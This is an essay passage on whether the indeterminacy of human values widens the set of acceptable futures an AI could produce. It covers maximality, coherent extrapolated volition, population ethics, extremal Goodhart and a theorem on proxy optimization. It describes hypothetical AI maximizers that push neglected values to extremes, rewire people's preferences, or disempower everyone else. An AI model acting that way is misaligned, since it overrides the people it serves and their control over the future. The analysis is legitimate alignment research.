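Economists call an option optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is better. (A maximal option need not be what a maximizer would pick, since a maximizer has an exact score to go by.) When an agent can compare every pair of options, the best options are both optimal and maximal. When it can't, there may be no optimal option, but there can still be maximal ones. The traditional example is Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it cannot decide which is better. If the ass can't compare the haystacks, neither is optimal, but both are maximal, and eating either is better than starving.

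Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, gives the reason for caring about maximal options. People often have to choose even when they haven't finished judging. A rule that allowed only optimal options would then leave them nothing to choose, and doing nothing is usually a choice too.

Among the four invented futures, the calm and balanced ones are maximal but not optimal, because each beats the other at some values of q. The striving future is not maximal, because the balanced one beats it at every q from 5% to 95%. But it still passes the permissive standard at a threshold of 6, so "good enough on some precisification" is a looser test than Sen's maximality.

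Philosophers have since asked how an agent should choose when it is indeterminate which option is best. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, gives the example of a machine called the Cabinet. A selfish man named Alpha is about to enter it, someone named Omega will come out, and no fact settles whether Omega is Alpha. A broker offers Alpha an investment that would make Omega rich, but Alpha would have to give up a party now. If Omega is Alpha, investing is worth 100 to Alpha and refusing is worth 10. If Omega is someone else, investing is worth −100 and refusing is worth −90.

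If the Cabinet gave Alpha a 50% chance of survival, the expected utility would be 0 for investing and −40 for refusing, so he should invest. If his survival is instead indeterminate, he has no probabilities to multiply by. On Williams's account, Alpha may then reasonably invest or refuse, and may even choose differently if he gets the same offer twice. Williams doesn't claim to prove that this is the right response. His account does rule out compromise between the two ways of settling whether Alpha survives, so Alpha has to act on one or the other.

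Bales (2017), in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, explains why this sort of freedom is attractive. If someone picks an option that is best on at least one precisification, a critic can object only by setting that precisification aside and relying on a different one, and the critic has no neutral basis for doing so. This is probably the best argument for the permissive standard. A person who ends up in the calm future can complain that her wishes count for too little there, but if values are indeterminate, she cannot say that anyone gave her wishes the wrong weight.

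Bales then shows that neutral criticism is sometimes possible after all. Alice is about to enter the Cabinet and can choose whether the person who comes out receives $20,000, receives $1, or watches Alice's brother receive $100,000. Alice wants money for herself. She values her brother's money as much as her own if she is there to see him get it, but otherwise she hates him and would rather he were poor. If the person who comes out is Alice, the gift to her brother is best, then the $20,000, then the $1. If it is someone else, Alice doesn't care how much that person gets, so the $20,000 and the $1 are equally good, and both are better than the gift.

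The $1 is therefore tied for best on one precisification, so a rule that permits anything best on some precisification permits Alice to take it. Permitting that would be absurd, because the $20,000 is never worse and might be better, which we can see without favouring any precisification. The striving future has the same defect. Someone who only wants a good enough future might not mind, but she would find it hard to explain why an AI should produce the striving future when it could produce the balanced one just as easily.

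Bales also considers hedging, which means choosing an option that is best on no precisification to avoid one that is worst on some. He leaves open whether this is ever right, but gives a case where it is clearly a bad choice. Bertha can take $100 before she enters the Cabinet, have $1,000 go to whoever comes out, or split the money by taking $50.01 before she enters and having $50.01 go to whoever comes out. Compared with taking the $100, splitting the money gains her two cents if she is the person who comes out and loses her nearly $50 if she isn't.

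Bales suggests ruling out such bargains by adding up each option's value over all the precisifications and choosing the option with the highest total. This works for Bertha, who should then arrange for the $1,000. But it removes most of what the optimist hoped to gain from indeterminacy, because an AI that followed the rule would again have a single exact objective. If we add up Armstrong's scores over every q from 5% to 95%, with equal weights, the totals rank futures exactly as q = 0.5 does. The equal weights also need defending. Bales mentions that if the person who leaves the Cabinet is very like Alice, it seems reasonable to give more weight to the precisification on which she survived. An AI might instead judge each option by its value on the precisification where it does worst, which would turn the strict standard into an objective.

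### Which standard the optimist needs

When the threshold is high, only the permissive standard makes the target larger than it would be if values were exact, so the optimist needs that standard. There are decent arguments for it. One is that the strict standard can leave no acceptable outcomes, and it seems unreasonable to condemn an AI for missing a target that doesn't exist. Another is that we apply something like the permissive standard to each other. Few people would say it was wrong for Sartre's student to join the Free French, or wrong for him to stay with his mother.

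However, these arguments concern choices somebody has to make. They show that the student may take either of two options when he can't avoid taking one, but not that either is good enough. If he had to choose between two prisons, he could reasonably pick either, though both would be bad. The arguments are also much weaker when the agent can wait. An AI able to remake the world could often leave a question for the people concerned to decide.

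It is also possible for a future to be wonderful on one precisification and appalling on another, and the permissive standard ignores everything but the wonderful score. A natural compromise is to require that a future be good enough on at least one precisification and disastrous on none. Let f be the score below which a future counts as a disaster. In the invented example, the share of futures that pass is

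(1 − f)ⁿ − (t − f)ⁿ

which is the chance that all n scores are at least f, minus the chance that all of them lie between f and t. With three precisifications, a threshold of 0.9 and a floor of 0.1, the share is 21.7%. This is still twice the 10% that one exact value function would accept. With a floor of 0.5 it is only 6.1%. Under the compromise, then, indeterminacy widens the target if we call only the very worst outcomes disasters, and narrows it if we are more demanding.

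Steiner is closer to the strict standard than his talk of a fuzzy blob suggests, because he wants an AI to avoid states in which the models of our preferences disagree. Armstrong claims that every future within his range of weights would be adequate. He may well be right, but if his threshold for adequacy is low enough, the claim would also be true under the strict standard, and indeterminacy would do little to explain it.

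### Acting where wishes agree

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal for AI that is similar to the strict standard. He starts with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky's AI would extend this reasoning to all of humanity and to much harder questions. It would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those extrapolated wishes agree.

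People's wishes may conflict, and even one person's wishes may not favor a single outcome. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases in which what someone would come to want is unpredictable, perhaps because it depends on decisions nobody has made yet. He uses "muddle" for cases in which the person contradicts herself, such as wanting a banana only until she has one. When there is a lot of spread, the AI is supposed to leave options open and wait. If there is too much spread and muddle to proceed, it should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

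Yudkowsky would let the AI act without unanimous agreement, and a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a slight, muddled one held by 60%. The AI needs more agreement to steer towards a more specific future, but much less to prevent something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't now understand. Yudkowsky thinks this might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping anyone who set out to destroy existing cheesecake.

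In a passage he added before publication, he worried that these rules would make it too hard to get enough agreement for any large improvement on the programmers' first attempt. He decided the rules belonged in a description of a pleasant world to live in, and should appear in the AI's initial design only if they didn't get in the way. Any rule close to the strict standard has this problem. When the AI does nothing because people's wishes diverge, the future that results may also be one that some precisifications reject.

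Much of the divergence Yudkowsky describes is disagreement between people, not indeterminacy. The same procedure could handle indeterminacy within one person by treating each precisification of her values as if it were a person. But a precisification has no feelings whose strength the AI could measure, so the AI would have to decide how much weight to give each one, and her values don't determine those weights.

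### An argument from population ethics

Eckersley reaches a similar conclusion about exact objectives by way of population ethics, which studies how to compare populations of different sizes. In Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, he draws on the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who proved that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy certain conditions that nearly everyone finds plausible. The simplest version has four conditions, and the proof goes round in a circle:

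1. Start with a population of extremely happy people. Make each of them slightly happier and add a great many people whose lives are barely worth living. Nobody is worse off and every new life is worth living, so the result is no worse.
2. Now share welfare out equally, at a level slightly above that of the people who were added. If the added group is large enough, this is no worse either, because equality matters and most people gain.
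3. Make everyone in this huge, equal population very slightly happier. That is definitely better.
4. The result is a vast number of lives barely worth living, and the steps so far make it better than the original population. But surely some population of extremely happy people is at least as good as any population of lives like these.

Any exact value function has to violate one of the conditions. Eckersley argues that it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a powerful system while people disagree so much about which condition to give up. Training an AI on human judgements doesn't avoid the problem, because any complete ranking the system ends up with will still violate one of the conditions, whether or not anybody intended it to.

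Eckersley suggests letting the AI's objective leave some pairs of outcomes incomparable. If we declare only the fourth pair incomparable, the other three comparisons still form a chain that settles the fourth the wrong way. So at least two of the conditions have to become uncertain. He also considers an AI that assigns probabilities to rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. With a circle of n + 1 steps, that minimum is 1/(n + 1).

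The theorem matters to the size of the target because a precisification has to agree with everything that people's values settle. If those values settled all four conditions, there would be no precisifications, and neither standard would make sense. If they leave at least two conditions open, some precisifications will violate one and some will violate another, and they will disagree about enormous populations. This disagreement is a problem for the strict standard because a powerful AI might bring such populations about.

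Population ethics could still be determinate, because one of the four intuitions that cannot all be true might simply be false. Some philosophers accept the vast population of barely worthwhile lives as better. Eckersley allows that there may be a correct complete ranking that we don't know. He also lacks a good account of how an AI should act when two options are incomparable. He lists doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random, searching for an option that is clearly better, treating the options as equal, and doing research to break the tie, and concedes that none is ideal.

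He ends by conjecturing that powerful agents with exact, open-ended objectives will nearly always try to disempower everyone else, and that agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless somebody threatens a wide range of those objectives. He argues that an agent that isn't sure what is best has less reason to stop others from acting as they choose. He proves neither conjecture, and an obvious worry about the second is that an AI could be unsure about population ethics but certain that it needed more computers.

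### How high is the threshold?

The choice of standard matters a great deal at a high threshold but hardly at all at a low one. Moorhouse and MacAskill set a high threshold, counting a future as "mostly great" only if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one. To illustrate how rare such futures might be, they treat a future's value as the product of independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

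With five factors, the average value is about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of only 0.034. One at the 99.9th percentile, which they treat as the best feasible future in this model, has a value of about 0.48. A mostly great future would then need to score about half of that, or 0.24, and a short calculation shows that roughly 1.5% of futures do. Using the 99.99th percentile instead, as in their formal definition, lowers the share to about 0.6%.

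Suppose that values are indeterminate between three precisifications, that each accepts 1.5% of futures, and that their scores are independent. The permissive standard then accepts about 4.4% of futures, and the strict standard accepts about three in a million. At this threshold, even the permissive standard leaves a small target unless there are a great many precisifications that accept very different futures.

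The product model is a toy, and its results depend on how many factors it has. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore also look at moral views directly. They call a view fussy if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best by its standards, and easygoing if a wide range does. Someone with an easygoing liberal outlook might be satisfied with what they call common-sense utopia, a society of a hundred billion happy and free people, with no war, little suffering and a restored Earth. They argue that most plausible views are much harder to satisfy.

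On some views, value keeps growing in proportion to the resources that people use well. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on these views an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. To achieve most of what is possible, a society would also have to put its resources to one of the best uses, which are probably far better than nearly all the others.

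If value has an upper limit, a modest utopia could get close to it, but only if the limit applies to the difference that humanity makes. A limit on the value of the whole universe wouldn't have this effect. The universe is so large that humanity can change its total value only slightly, and over such a small range value would still rise almost linearly.

Even then, much depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Suppose it totals the good and bad things separately and applies a limit to each total before combining them. A civilization that covered every reachable star could then lose half its value because of one star system's worth of misery. If the view instead subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, it is easygoing but has strange results. A million galaxies of bliss and a million galaxies of equally intense misery would cancel out, and adding one common-sense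 utopia around a single star would make the whole future mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are a small minority and not very plausible.

Moorhouse and MacAskill leave indeterminacy out of their argument by considering only views that can rank every pair of prospects. The argument still matters to the optimist because a precisification is itself a complete ranking. If they are right, most precisifications are fussy, and about different things. For example, some environmentalist views would keep most of the cosmos as a nature reserve, which other views would count as wasting nearly all of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill remark that there is often no safe option that would be great on most reasonable views, so the strict region may be empty at their threshold.

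They discuss what to do when we are unsure which view is right. Suppose we divide our confidence equally between three views: that value has no limits, that it has limits in both directions, and that it has only an upper limit. If the best future is worth 1, common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing on the first view and 0.8 on the other two. The average is a little over a half, so common-sense utopia barely counts as mostly great. But this average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally important on all three views, and nothing about the views requires that.

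The assumption makes a large practical difference. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious plan, which has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, with an ambitious one, which has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The cautious plan is far better if we equate the views in the way just described, but only slightly better if we equate how widely values vary on each view. The ambitious plan is much better if we compare the views two at a time, looking for outcomes on which they seem to agree. The more plausible methods give extra weight to the unlimited view, which is fussy, so Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a fair treatment of uncertainty is fussy too. Bales's proposal to add up values across precisifications also needs a common scale, which it doesn't supply.

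If all we want is to avoid disaster, though, the acceptable region is large even under the strict standard. Moorhouse and MacAskill separate the chance of avoiding a future of almost no value, which they call Surviving, from the expected value of the future if we do avoid one, which they call Flourishing. Common-sense utopia may have only a tiny fraction of the value of the best future on some views, but it is better than extinction on all three views in their example. At that threshold the precisifications agree about a great many futures. The agreement is not quite unanimous, because on some views that focus on suffering, spreading to other stars would itself be a catastrophe.

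This is how MacAskill can be fairly optimistic about avoiding disaster and still expect the future to fall far short of the best possible one. According to Forethought, he once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be, later raised this to about 10%, and then settled on 5–10%.

The precisifications may also agree less the further the future departs from the present. Forethought compares moral views to people who set out from the same spot. Whichever way they walk, they are still close together after ten metres, but they could be far apart after a hundred miles. Once the advocates of two views have done everything they agree on, the next step towards the best future on one view may rule out the best future on the other.

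## Why would a strong maximizer go to the edge?

A maximizer doesn't pick a future at random, so we can't infer its chance of landing in the acceptable region from the region's size. Critics of the large-target argument reply that the maximizer will probably pick an extreme future, and that the indeterminacy of human values is least reassuring for extreme futures.

### From open values to an exact objective

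A maximizer needs a score for every option, so its objective has to settle every comparison that people's values leave open. Armstrong accepts any weight on preferences from 5% to 95%, but an AI that maximizes his formula has to use a single weight, such as 31%. The designers may pick the number, or training may produce it without anyone noticing. The AI will then choose whichever of two futures scores higher at 31%, even if the other scores higher at 32% and no fact determines which weight is right.

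Eckersley's agents with incomplete objectives could leave such comparisons open, but they wouldn't be maximizers in this sense. Armstrong may doubt that they would stay that way. A commenter on *Goodhart: Endgame* suggests that Armstrong wants an AI to end up with a utility function because only a utility maximizer would still endorse its way of making decisions after reflecting on it.

Even if people would be content with many different futures, the AI will not be indifferent between them. Suppose a diner asks a waiter for any of the twelve vegetarian dishes on the menu. A waiter who picks at random will probably bring something ordinary, but one who earns commission will bring the truffle risotto every time because it is the most expensive. Adding more vegetarian dishes won't change that unless one of them costs more.

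### Why the highest score tends to be extreme

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested giving AIs the goal of making people smile, learned from pictures of smiling faces. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful AI with this goal would fill everything within its reach with tiny molecular smiley faces. He calls the general problem edge instantiation. The option that scores highest on an objective tends to lie at an edge of the possible outcomes, and may be a very odd example of what the designers had in mind or not an example at all.

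The objective doesn't specify the size of the faces, but the AI makes them as small as possible because that yields the most faces from a limited amount of matter. If each molecular smile weighs a billionth of a gram, the matter in one 60-kilogram person is enough for 60 trillion.

Ambiguity alone would not have this effect, because many things count as smiles, and an AI that produced one at random might produce a laughing baby or a holiday photograph. The maximizer reliably chooses the molecules instead. Banning one extreme also tends to lead the AI to another. If the designers require every smile to be at least five centimetres wide, the AI can make the smiles as thin as possible. A weaker AI might give no warning of this, because if it can only tell jokes, making people smile is almost the same task as making them happy.

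Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, describes the general pattern in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He observes that when an objective depends on only k of the n variables that describe the world, a system optimizing it will often "set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which is a problem if people care about one of them. The system is most likely to push a variable to an extreme when that variable competes with the objective. A company that maximizes the number of parcels it delivers has no reason to change the colour of its vans, but it does have a reason to cut its drivers' sleep, because they deliver nothing while asleep.

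*AGI is likely to be cautious* disputes Russell's observation because an AI is likely to push the other variables to extremes only if it knows its environment perfectly, which no real AI would. Uncertainty does give an AI some reason for restraint. If it doesn't know what it will need, it may keep forests, spare parts and people who can repair things. But this caution protects the AI's own objective. An AI that wanted smiles and wasn't sure its factories were safe might cover the surrounding continent with defences, which would be a different kind of extreme.

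### Extremal Goodhart

An extreme outcome would be welcome if the objective were exactly right, but objectives are usually proxies, and proxies are least reliable at the extremes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways optimization can break the link between a proxy and a goal, two of which require only selection for high scores.

Regressional Goodhart is the milder kind. In it, the proxy M equals the goal G plus random noise, so selecting for a high M gets some real quality and some luck. If G and the noise follow bell curves centred on zero with the same spread, half of M is luck on average. An option that scores 2 is then worth 1 on average, and one that scores 6 is worth 3. High scores overstate an option's value, but selecting for a higher score still gets a better option on average.

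In extremal Goodhart, selection moves the world to a region where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. This can happen because someone learned too simple a relationship. Suppose a cook is making soup for a hundred people, and m grams of salt improve its flavour by m − 0.01m² points. If she tests only up to 5 grams, each gram seems to add about one point, and she may adopt the weight of salt as her proxy. The soup is best at 50 grams. At 100 grams it is no better than with no salt, and at 200 grams it is much worse.

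More tests in the same range would help the cook detect the curve, but they wouldn't help in cases where a different process takes over beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of the relationship between height and wind speed, which changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Someone could learn it perfectly near the ground and still be wrong about wind speeds higher up.

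The philosopher Joe Carlsmith says in *An even deeper atheism* that extremal Goodhart is the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument that human values are fragile. He reconstructs it roughly as follows. A slightly wrong utility function may correlate with the right one in a small set of options, but extreme optimization searches a far larger set, where the correlation breaks down. The score of the best option on the wrong function then gives no information about its score on the right one, so we should expect that option to be as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is worth almost nothing to people.

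Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight. He says someone still has to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. The cook's proxy fails because too much salt spoils soup, but a proxy for the size of a charitable donation might keep working as long as there was money to give.

### A theorem about neglected attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give one such explanation by proving a version of Russell's observation. They describe the world by L attributes. People's utility U rises with every attribute, and so does a cost C. Because resources are limited, a state is possible only if C ≤ 0. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The AI's proxy rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. The AI changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as it can be.

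If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy ignores will be at its lower bound. If one were above that bound, the AI could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so the state couldn't have been final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The best state has 5 of each, a total of 20. Suppose the site starts with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 18, and no attribute can fall below zero. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, the AI ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, a total of about 14.1.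 Utility may well rise at first, as it did in their own calculation, before it falls.

A fall from 18 to 14 isn't a catastrophe, but their main theorem shows when losses have no limit. It relies on a condition they call compactness, which roughly means that, for any level of utility, changing the world far enough in any direction either requires more resources than are available or takes utility below that level. Provided that the ignored attribute can fall low enough, maximizing any proxy that ignores an attribute will take utility below any given level if and only if this condition holds. They show that diminishing returns are sufficient for compactness, given some further assumptions about how utilities and resource requirements add up.

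An example from Neth shows how the lower bound matters. Utility is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, but the proxy counts only x. A state is possible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If beauty can't fall below 0, maximizing the proxy gives happiness of about 4.25 and no beauty, for a total of 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, happiness rises only to about 4.32 and the total drops to about −5.7. If beauty can fall to −100, the total is about −95.7, because the AI gives up 100 more units of beauty than it did with a bound of 0, and gains only about 0.07 units of happiness.

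In the published reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (NeurIPS 2020), one referee sums up the theorem as saying roughly that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if some part of the space is arbitrarily bad. That is a fair description, and it shows how much the result depends on such a region existing. Neth points out, in a related criticism, that if the world in his example starts with 2 of each attribute and beauty can't fall below 0, maximizing the proxy raises the total from 4 to 4.25. He also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can obviously fail in those cases too.

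Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds if the proxy ignores some attribute that is above its minimum today, and every possible state in which that attribute is at its minimum would be worse than the present. When this condition holds, maximizing the proxy will eventually make the world worse than it is now. For example, a university department might publish more papers by making each a little less significant, and this could be a good trade for a while. But if the papers had no significance at all, no number of them would make up for that loss.

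Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, not an exact value function, and Neth notes that the ranking may be incomplete. Suppose that, by people's values, a world without freedom would definitely be worse than today's. It is then worse on every way of making those values precise, so having many such ways doesn't make an AI whose proxy ignores freedom any safer.

These results concern the long run and don't show how soon the damage begins. The model has no uncertainty, and in its basic form nobody intervenes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people could avoid the losses if the AI left unchanged every attribute the proxy ignores and the proxy was accurate about the rest. People could also keep replacing the proxy so that it always counted the attributes that mattered most at the time. This works if the AI wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up.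 People could reach the best possible state by combining the two methods. Neth replies that people would have to measure every attribute and its importance, and that they use proxies because they can't.

### Dividing resources between pleasure and preferences

Armstrong's formula counts both pleasure and preferences, so one might expect a moderate weight to lead to a moderate future. The following example is invented, but it shows why this may not happen. An AI has one unit of resources. It spends a share x on fulfilling people's preferences and the rest on giving them pleasure. If returns are linear, so that twice the resources produce twice the result, the score is

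q·x + (1 − q)·(1 − x)

Raising x changes the score at a rate of 2q − 1, whatever the value of x. The AI therefore puts everything into preferences if q is above 0.5 and everything into pleasure if q is below 0.5. It has no reason to go to either extreme if q is exactly 0.5, but this is the only exception.

Now suppose that doubling the result takes four times the resources. The score becomes

q·√x + (1 − q)·√(1 − x)

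This is highest when a little more spending would add equally to the score on either side, which happens when

x = q² / (q² + (1 − q)²)

With logarithmic returns, which diminish even faster, the best share is x = q. The table also includes almost linear returns, where the result grows as the 0.9 power of the resources.

| Weight on preferences (q) | Linear | 0.9 power | Square root | Logarithmic |
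|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | almost 0% | 0.3% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0.02% | 15.5% | 30% |
| 0.49 | 0% | 40.1% | 48.0% | 49% |
| 0.51 | 100% | 59.9% | 52.0% | 51% |
| 0.95 | 100% | almost 100% | 99.7% | 95% |

The percentages are the shares of resources the AI spends on preferences. Armstrong excluded q = 0 as a disaster, but with linear returns, an AI that uses q = 0.3 produces the same future as one that uses q = 0.

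The problem gets worse with more components. If ten components compete for the same resources with linear returns, the one with the largest weight gets all of them, even if its weight is 10.1% and the others are 9.99% each.

Returns could be linear even though a second dinner is rarely as good as the first, because the AI could give the second dinner to someone else. On some of the moral views that Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss, value is proportional to resources, and a precisification of that kind would make the AI's choice nearly all or nothing.

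The way an objective combines its components matters as well as the weights. For any future in which no component can be increased without reducing another, some objective that never penalizes more of anything will rate that future best. One such objective penalizes each future by its largest shortfall from that future on any single component, so that future scores zero and every other scores less. Besides knowing that an AI's objective includes everything people care about, we would need to know how it trades those things against each other.

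### What harm is there at the edge of the acceptable region?

An outcome at the edge of what is possible may lie far outside the acceptable region, as the molecular smiles do. But suppose the AI has to stay within the acceptable region, and its objective pushes it to the edge of that region. An optimist can point out that the outcome is still acceptable. Critics often skip this objection, but there are several possible answers to it.

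The simplest reason is that the AI may be mistaken about where the edge is. Suppose a future is good enough as long as the novelty in people's lives is within 1 unit of the ideal, but the AI thinks the limit is 1.1. If it picked a level at random from the range it considers safe, it would leave the acceptable region about 9% of the time, but if its objective rises with novelty, it will choose 1.1 and leave every time. Even if its estimates of the limit are as likely to be too low as too high, it will overstep half the time. If there are ten such limits, its mistakes about them are independent, and its objective pushes against all of them, it will stay within every limit about once in a thousand attempts.

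This is a good reason to worry about maximizers, but it would apply equally if human values were exact. Engineers deal with this sort of error by leaving a margin, and a wide acceptable region makes that easier, which helps the optimist's case. But the margin has to be larger than the error, and extremal Goodhart gives us reason to expect larger errors in unfamiliar places.

If human values are indeterminate, the edge may also have no exact location, because the range of precisifications has vague boundaries. An AI that went to the edge would then produce a borderline case. This isn't much of a harm in itself, because a future slightly beyond a borderline case is usually only slightly worse.

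The danger is greater when people approve changes one at a time. Losing a single hair doesn't make a man bald, and there may likewise be no single step that takes the world from acceptable to unacceptable. Someone who compares each step only with the one before might approve a thousand steps and end up with a terrible outcome. An AI that chose at random would be unlikely to find such a path, but a maximizer would look for it if the outcome at the end scored well.

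A future could also be ideal on one precisification and terrible on others. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines around San Francisco. All the lines follow the same route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which train you take. After that they separate and end on opposite sides of the map. Moral theories agree that stealing from the poor is wrong because people developed them to fit cases like that. In the extreme, one theory might imply that we should fill the universe with rats on heroin, while another might imply that everyone should sing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stones.

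Precisifications may diverge in the same way. Competition for resources makes this worse, since resources the AI uses for pleasure can't go toward preferences. In the example with square-root returns, an AI that uses q = 0.3 gets about 72% of the best possible score when judged by q = 0.7. An AI that uses q = 0.05 gets only about 10% when judged by q = 0.95. With linear returns, the figures are 43% and 5%.

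Someone who accepts the permissive standard may be unmoved, because on that standard one favourable precisification is enough. But the standard gets part of its appeal from cases like Sartre's student, who has to choose between two options that each have a lot to be said for them. It looks much less reasonable when a maximizer decides what the options are. A maximizer searches every possible future for the one that best suits a single weight, and it will give up almost everything that matters at other weights for a small gain at its own.

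Carlsmith worries that this argument proves too much. Extremal Goodhart has no obvious exception for differences between people, so it seems to imply that most people's ideal futures would be nearly worthless to one another. It might even imply that you should distrust the person you will be after reading a moving book. He doesn't accept this, and thinks a great many people would produce a future much better than paperclips. If he is right, the different ways of making one person's values precise may not conflict so badly either, since they presumably have even more in common.

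Steiner argues that human preferences break down in strange enough states of the world. In the comments on *Goodhart: Endgame*, he added that he wouldn't trust his evaluation of a situation if someone had picked that situation because his evaluations of it were so odd.

Suppose an AI with a high q finds it difficult to give people what they want, so it alters them to want only for the sun to rise. Each sunrise satisfies all their preferences, but it isn't clear that they still have preferences of the kind U_p was supposed to measure. If no precisification applies to this future, it isn't bad under any of them, and Steiner needs another reason to call it bad. He can appeal to the preferences people have now, since most of us would object to becoming creatures like that. But then our values do determine that this future is bad, and the AI has left the acceptable region.

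### When hard optimization does little damage

Even the most powerful maximizer will do well if its proxy is close enough to people's values everywhere. Let u be the true value function and v the proxy, and suppose that they never differ by more than ε on any possible future. Let w* be the best future according to u and w′ the best according to v. Then

u(w′) ≥ v(w′) − ε ≥ v(w*) − ε ≥ u(w*) − 2ε

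The middle step holds because w′ scores at least as high as w* on the proxy. If the two functions never differ by more than 3 points on a scale of 100, maximizing the proxy loses at most 6 points.

An AI whose values are right about almost every outcome could still choose a terrible one. Suppose a machine scores a thousand possible doses of a drug and is right about 999 of them, but gives the highest score to a lethal dose. Picking at random would select the lethal dose one time in a thousand, while a maximizer would select it every time. Designers who test an AI's values on a sample of futures could miss an error like this. The example doesn't show that training is likely to produce such an error, and a mistake about a single isolated option seems rather contrived.

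The bound also applies to two precisifications, with one of them in place of the proxy. In Armstrong's formula, changing the weight from q to q′ changes a future's score by (q′ − q)(U_p − U_h). If U_p and U_h both lie between 0 and 1, no score can change by more than the difference between the weights. An AI that uses q = 0.45 can therefore lose at most 0.2, twice that difference, by the standards of q = 0.55. With linear returns it loses 0.1, because it scores 0.45 when it could have scored 0.55. The loss is this small even though the AI devotes no resources to preferences, so an extreme future isn't always bad. For weights of 0.05 and 0.95 the bound is 1.8, which is uninformative because scores only range from 0 to 1.

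Diminishing returns can keep the best outcome away from the extremes, as in the logarithmic column of the table, but only for things the objective includes. If the objective omits something people value, diminishing returns make its loss worse, because the last units the AI takes away are the ones people value most. This is how diminishing returns can help produce the unlimited losses in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

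Real AIs also might not optimize so intensely. Carlsmith considers the assumption that they would questionable, along with several other assumptions about AI. An AI could be extremely capable without pursuing any of its goals as far as possible. It could also get nearly everything it wants from a small share of the available resources and have little to gain from the rest.

How strongly an AI must pursue a goal to cause a disaster depends on the goal. Paperclips have so little to do with human values that an AI pursuing them even weakly would be no use to anyone. An AI with a slightly odd idea of honesty might behave well unless it took honesty to extremes. Carlsmith asks whether designers could give AIs values that saturate, so that beyond some point the AIs no longer care about getting more resources. A simple cap on the score may not achieve this, since the AI could keep using resources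 to make sure it had reached the cap.

So we can't say how fragile human values are without saying what kind of agent will act on them. A reviewer of Grace's essay made this point by treating fragility as how much worse the outcome becomes when we slightly change the motives of whichever agent shapes the future. That depends on how that agent acts on its motives and on what everyone else does. In the example with linear returns and q = 0.3, a maximizer spends nothing on preferences. An agent with the same objective that chose at random among all divisions scoring within 10% of the best would spend about 9% on them on average, and up to 17.5%.

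## Is an AI that stops at "good enough" safer?

A maximizer gives up a good future for any other that scores slightly higher. A satisficer has no reason to, because it accepts any option whose score reaches a set threshold. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon proposed this rule as a more realistic account of how people choose. He saw no evidence that anyone facing a complicated decision ranks every possible outcome and works out which option is best.

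One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house, who decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it. She would presumably rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but offers often arrive one at a time, and she may have to accept or refuse each before she sees the next. Looking for a good option can also take far less work than looking for the best. In chess, eight moves by each player can go about 10²⁴ ways. When Simon searched only for clearly good positions in two middle games, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play.

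He also considers someone comparing jobs that differ in salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige. She sets a minimum for each and accepts a job that meets them all, so she doesn't have to decide how much salary a pleasant climate is worth. In *Satisficing*, a review of more than 60 years of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) point out that this method allows for values people can't measure on a single scale.

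Satisficing therefore seems to suit indeterminate values. Suppose an AI has to choose one of the four invented futures that scores at least 5 for pleasure and at least 5 for wishes fulfilled. The striving and balanced futures both pass, so the AI can take whichever it finds first, and nobody has to decide how much pleasure counts against fulfilled wishes.

However, people satisfice largely because searching takes time and effort, and an AI might compare a million plans in the time it takes a person to read one. An AI also has to come up with its own plans, including some that nobody would have thought to forbid, whereas the house seller chooses among offers that other people make. Artinger and colleagues conclude that satisficing usually does worse than optimizing when the options and probabilities are known, but can do very well when people can't foresee what might happen. They judge strategies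 by measures such as profit and accurate prediction, so their work is evidence that satisficing can be effective, but it provides little evidence about whether a satisficing AI would be safe.

### Two agents that share a name

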